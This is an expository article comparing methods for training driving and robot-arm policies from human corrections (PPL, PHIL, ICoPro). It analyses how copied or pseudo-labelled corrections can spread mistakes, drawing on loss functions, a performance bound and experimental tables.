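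A person who steps in early because of the preview does most of their driving in safe states, so the data contain few examples of what to do closer to the danger. The copied labels are supposed to provide those missing examples.

At every step under human control, the system simulates the agent's proposed action L steps ahead and stores a preference pair for the current state and for each of the L predicted states. When L is 4, each step of human driving yields five pairs, so 2,900 steps yield 14,500 pairs, 11,600 of them for predicted states.

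For each pair, training minimises the loss

$$-\ln \sigma\big(\beta \ln \pi(a_h\,|\,s) - \beta \ln \pi(a_n\,|\,s)\big),$$

where π(a|s) is the probability that the policy takes action a in state s, a_h is the person's action, a_n is the agent's, and β is 0.1. Only the ratio of the two probabilities matters. A policy that brakes with probability 0.9 and holds its speed with probability 0.09 has the same loss as one with probabilities of 0.001 and 0.0001, although the second policy almost always does something else. PPL therefore adds an imitation loss, which raises the probability of the person's actions in the states where they took them.

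### One bend at four steps and at eight

Suppose the car is approaching the mountain bend too fast. The agent is about to hold its speed, the preview shows the car leaving the road, and the person brakes. Braking is also right at the first four predicted states, where the car would still be on dry, straight road. Braking makes little difference at the next three. At the eighth, the car would be on black ice in the middle of the bend, where braking would make it slide and holding its speed would be safer.

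All five pairs are right when L is 4, but when L is 8, the last of the nine pairs wrongly teaches the policy to brake on ice. No human evidence contradicts that pair, because the person braked early and the real car never reached the ice at that speed. The policy can then generalise the mistake to other icy bends, including ones it approaches at a sensible speed.

### What the bound says about the horizon

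Cai, Peng and Zhou, who developed PPL, prove a limit on how much worse the agent can be than the person. For a small β,

$$J(\pi_h) - J(\pi_n) = O\!\left(\sqrt{\epsilon + \delta_{\text{pref}}} + \delta_{\text{dist}}\right),$$

where J is the expected return, π_h is the person's policy and π_n is the agent's. The O means that the formula leaves out constant factors.

The first term, ε, is the optimisation error. It measures how much worse the trained agent fits the recorded pairs than the person's own policy would.

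The label error, δ_pref, measures how much the recorded pairs differ from the pairs that would result from observing the person and the agent at each predicted state. It is 0 if the two sets have the same distribution and 1 if they have nothing in common. Copying the correction "brake" onto predicted states on ice increases this error.

The last term, δ_dist, compares the states in the preference data with the states the agent visits when it drives alone. It also runs from 0 to 1 and is large if the agent often ends up in states that have no pairs.

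A larger L covers more of the states ahead, which should lower δ_dist, but it also makes the copied labels less likely to be right, which raises δ_pref. The numbers in the table are invented to show how this trade-off can produce a best value of L. They set ε to 0 and ignore the constants.

| L | δ_dist | δ_pref | Limit on the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 0.30 | 0.04 | 0.50 |
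| 8 | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.65 |

Even a few wrong labels can raise the limit considerably, because it includes the square root of the label error. A label error of 0.04 adds as much to the limit as a state mismatch of 0.2.

A designer can't use the bound to choose L. In the full formula, the square-root term limits a distance between the two policies that can never exceed 1. With a β of 0.1 and an ε of 0, this term passes 1 when the label error is about 0.07, and above that it no longer restricts the distance. The label error can easily be larger than 0.07 because it counts any difference between actions as a complete mismatch, so steering one degree differently from the person counts as much as steering forty degrees differently.

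The claim that a longer L lowers δ_dist may also fail once the agent has learned to brake before the bend. The predicted states come from repeating an action the person rejected, and the agent now rarely reaches them, so adding more may make the data less like its own driving.

### Faster learning with fewer human steps

Five university students with driving licences trained agents in MetaDrive using a gamepad. Each agent trained for 10,000 steps, which took about 12 minutes with PPL, and then drove alone in a separate test environment.

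| Method | Steps driven by the person | Test success |
|---|---|---|
| PPL | 2,900 | 76% |
| PVP | 4,900 | 46% |
| IWR | 5,200 | 23% |
| HACO | 6,300 | 11% |
| EIL | 6,900 | 1% |

PVP, the value-backup method, did far better in its own MetaDrive tests, which used about three times as much human driving. Its 46% here therefore probably reflects the short training run, and the comparison mainly shows that PPL learns faster.

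In experiments where a trained driving policy acted as the expert, PPL reached 80% success after 6,000 steps, 1,200 of them driven by the expert. PVP reached 56% after 10,000 steps, 2,500 of them driven by the expert. A preview might help people give better corrections whatever the training method, but that can't explain PPL's lead here, because the simulated expert took over under the same rule for every method, based on the predicted path.

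Cai, Peng and Zhou removed or changed parts of the method, using the same kind of expert. They trained each version in the next table for 10,000 steps.

| Version | Test success |
|---|---|
| Full PPL | 81% |
| Imitation only, without preference pairs | 42% |
| Preference pairs only, without imitation | 4% |
| Imitating the copied actions instead of comparing them | 36% |
| Random action in place of the expert's in each pair | 45% |
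| Random action in place of the agent's in each pair | 38% |

The collapse to 4% is consistent with the weakness of a loss that depends only on a ratio. Without imitation, nothing keeps the policy close to actions the expert would take.

Imitating the copied actions worked slightly worse than leaving out the predicted states. Imitation assumes that the copied action is right, while a preference pair assumes only that it is better than another action. Even if the person brakes gently now, a car half a second closer to the bend may need to brake hard. Braking gently is then the wrong target for that state, although it may still be better than holding speed.

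The gap between 42% and 81% combines the effect of copying with the effect of the pairs at the real intervened states, because the version without preference pairs lacked both kinds. Results also depended heavily on the choice of loss. One alternative preference loss reached 80%, but it needed a reference policy trained on 10,000 expert steps. Two others reached only 35% and 32%, worse than using no pairs.

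The experiment that varied the horizon, L, is better evidence about the copied corrections. Success rose as L increased from 2 to 4, then levelled off and eventually fell. An L of 4 covers 0.4 seconds of driving. With any L from 3 to 5, PPL did better after 10,000 steps than PVP did after 15,000.

We would expect this pattern from the bound, but the experiment measured success, not the share of wrong labels. Comparing each copied label with the simulated expert's action at that predicted state would show how often the copies are wrong. It would also show whether L should vary with the situation, since a correction can probably be copied further ahead on a straight motorway than on a mountain bend.

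PPL also did well on two simulated robot-arm tasks with simulated experts. It succeeded 80% of the time at wiping a table after 200 steps of expert control, compared with 58% for PVP after 2,300. With an L of 6, it succeeded 51% of the time at placing a metal ring over a peg, compared with 35% for PVP with almost the same amount of expert data.

### What the noise tests leave out

PPL needs a prediction of where the agent's action would lead. In most experiments the simulator supplied this prediction, but a real car could not rely on a simulator. Replacing the simulator's predictions with those of a simple formula for the car's motion lowered the success rate only from 81% to 78%, even though the formula assumed that all other traffic stood still.

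Cai, Peng and Zhou also added random noise to the predicted states. PPL still beat the other methods with noise up to 25% of the size of the state vector in driving and table wiping, and up to 12.5% in the ring task.

These tests put the labels at slightly wrong states but don't cover cases where the person's action is wrong. PPL assumes the person always knows the best action and carries it out accurately, so if someone swerves too hard, an L of 4 turns that one mistake into five pairs. Random noise may also do less harm than a consistent error, such as a prediction model always leaving out ice.

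A short horizon is PPL's main protection against wrong copies. The imitation loss also helps, but directly only at states where the person drove. If the agent later brakes on ice during training, the person can intervene and supply a better action there. The old pair stays in the dataset, though, so the policy then trains on conflicting data. PPL never checks individual copied labels. All its experiments were in simulation, so we don't know how well the copies would work on a real road or robot.

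### Comparing two movements from the same real state

A method can preview a robot's future states without copying corrections onto them. In *Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes*, Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) use a preview to correct a real robot arm, but train only on states the robot reached. Their method, PHIL, also trains the policy directly.

The operator wears a headset that shows the arm's planned movement as two coloured lines in the room, one for each fingertip of the gripper. The lines cover the next 30 actions, or 1.5 seconds, and the policy produces a new plan every half second. The preview shows the policy's own plan, so it doesn't require a model of how objects will respond.

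If the plan looks wrong, the operator takes over. The policy keeps producing plans, but the robot doesn't carry them out. PHIL pairs each rejected plan with the 30 actions the robot took from the same state, and trains the policy to favour those actions over the plan. A correction can therefore affect other states only if the policy generalises to them.

When the operator lets go, PHIL treats the latest plan on display as accepted and never uses it as a bad example. This removes one source of wrong labels, but others remain. Suppose the operator controls the arm for 18 steps, and the policy produces plans at the first step and ten steps later. The second plan counts as accepted. The first is paired with 30 actions, of which 18 came from the operator and 12 from the policy after the operator let go. Those 12 count as part of the correction, although no person chose them. If the operator is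 slow to hand back control, PHIL also labels some good plans as rejected.

Jiang, Jiang and colleagues compared PHIL with HG-DAgger, which copied the operator's actions from ordinary corrections made without a preview. Both used five attempts with corrections. Averaged over the tasks and amounts of initial training data, a policy trained from scratch succeeded 70.3% of the time with PHIL and 44.0% with HG-DAgger, while a large pretrained policy succeeded 76.9% of the time with PHIL and 57.8% with HG-DAgger.

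That comparison changes both the corrections and the training method. The table separates their effects, using policies trained on few demonstrations. "Early" corrections were made with the preview and "late" ones without it. The mixed set combines two early attempts with three late ones.

| Training method | Corrections | Pick up a banana | Fold a towel | Cook a carrot | Put a lemon in a drawer |
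|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 36% | 24% | 4% | 0% |
| Copying | Late | 56% | 48% | 24% | 20% |
| Copying | Early | 56% | 40% | 28% | 36% |
| Copying | Mixed | 60% | 52% | 36% | 60% |
| Preference pairs | Late | 48% | 36% | 24% | 16% |
| Preference pairs | Early | 56% | 68% | 52% | 40% |
| Preference pairs | Mixed | 16% | 20% | 0% | 12% |

Each figure comes from 25 attempts, so a difference of 4 points is a single attempt. Preference pairs clearly helped with early corrections on the towel and carrot tasks, but with late corrections they did no better than copying on any task.

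The mixed set gave the most surprising results. Copying did best with it, averaging 52%, close to the 54% for preference pairs with early corrections. But preference training with the mixed set did worse than no extra training on three of the four tasks. One possible explanation, which Jiang, Jiang and colleagues don't test, is that the early and late corrections contradict each other. After a late correction, the preferred movement may be to back away from an error, whereas after an early one it is to go straight on with the task. If the policy barely distinguishes the states, the pairs train it to move in opposite directions.

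A separate experiment shows corrections spreading to states where they are unwanted. Jiang, Jiang and colleagues counted how often the robot made a recovery movement when nothing had gone wrong. Policies that copied late corrections did this 214 times in 120 successful attempts, compared with 21 times for policies that copied early corrections. Corrections made up a similar share of the training data in both cases. Late corrections often include recovering from a mistake, and the policies had evidently learned to make the recovery movements even when there was no mistake.

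### Labels from the agent's own value network

The learning system can also label unseen states by filling in the missing human labels itself. *Reinforcement Learning from Imperfect Corrective Actions and Proxy Rewards* (Jiang, Feng and colleagues, 2025) does this with ICoPro, a method that learns a value function Q and picks the action with the highest value.

In ICoPro, a person watches short recordings of the agent rather than intervening, and can choose a moment and name a better action. The agent also receives a proxy reward, an approximate reward written by the designer, such as −1 for a crash.

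Training first fits the person's corrections with the loss

$$\max_a\big[Q(s,a) + \ell(a_h,a)\big] - Q(s,a_h),$$

where ℓ is 0 for the person's action and 0.05 for every other action. Suppose braking, the person's choice, has a value of 0.50, and the best alternative has a value of 0.48. The loss is then 0.53 − 0.50 = 0.03. It reaches 0 once braking leads by at least 0.05. Unlike PVP's labels, this loss doesn't fix the value at any particular number, which makes it easier to combine with a reward.

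ICoPro then trains on the proxy reward by TD learning, which also carries the effects of corrections back to earlier states. At the same time, it applies the loss above to recorded states without a human label, however far they are from a correction. For these states it uses a pseudo-label, the action that a delayed copy of the value network currently ranks highest.

A pseudo-label contains no new human evidence. If the network has wrongly generalised "brake" from a dry bend to an icy one, the pseudo-label for the icy bend will also be "brake". Training on that label strengthens the mistake, and the next pseudo-label is then likely to repeat it.

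Several parts of the method counter this. Human labels stay in the training data, with the same total weight as the pseudo-labels. The delayed copy changes only once or twice between rounds of human feedback, so the pseudo-labels don't shift at every update. Most importantly, the proxy reward provides separate evidence. If braking on ice leads to crashes, TD learning lowers its value, and the pseudo-label changes once another action ranks first. But this works only for mistakes that the proxy reward penalises. If the person dislikes harsh braking and the reward covers only crashes, it can't correct a pseudo-label for harsh braking.

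Jiang, Feng and colleagues tested ICoPro mainly with simulated people, who labelled at most 1% of the agent's steps. Across seven Atari games, the average score was 10% to 53% higher with pseudo-labels than without them when human labels were scarce, and 5% to 31% higher when there were more. However, results varied widely between repeated runs, and pseudo-labels made little difference in a simpler driving simulation.

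The gain may come from more stable training rather than from spreading corrections. Pseudo-labels also keep the network close to its earlier version, which can stabilize training even if they add no information about what the person wants. Jiang, Feng and colleagues offer both interpretations, and their experiments don't distinguish between them.

In a small test with real human feedback, a car trained on 500 labels and a reward that only penalised crashes overtook others at high speed and crashed in 22% of drives. A car trained to copy the same labels without the reward crashed in 41%. Training on the reward alone never produced such fast driving, so the combination did better than either source.

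The tests with bad labels are the most useful for judging whether a mistake will spread. When Jiang, Feng and colleagues replaced some corrections with random actions, ICoPro still performed well as long as fewer than a quarter were random. They then used labels from weaker simulated players, who could be wrong about both where to correct and what to do instead. ICoPro still overcame many of these errors, but more labels from these players tended to make the results worse.
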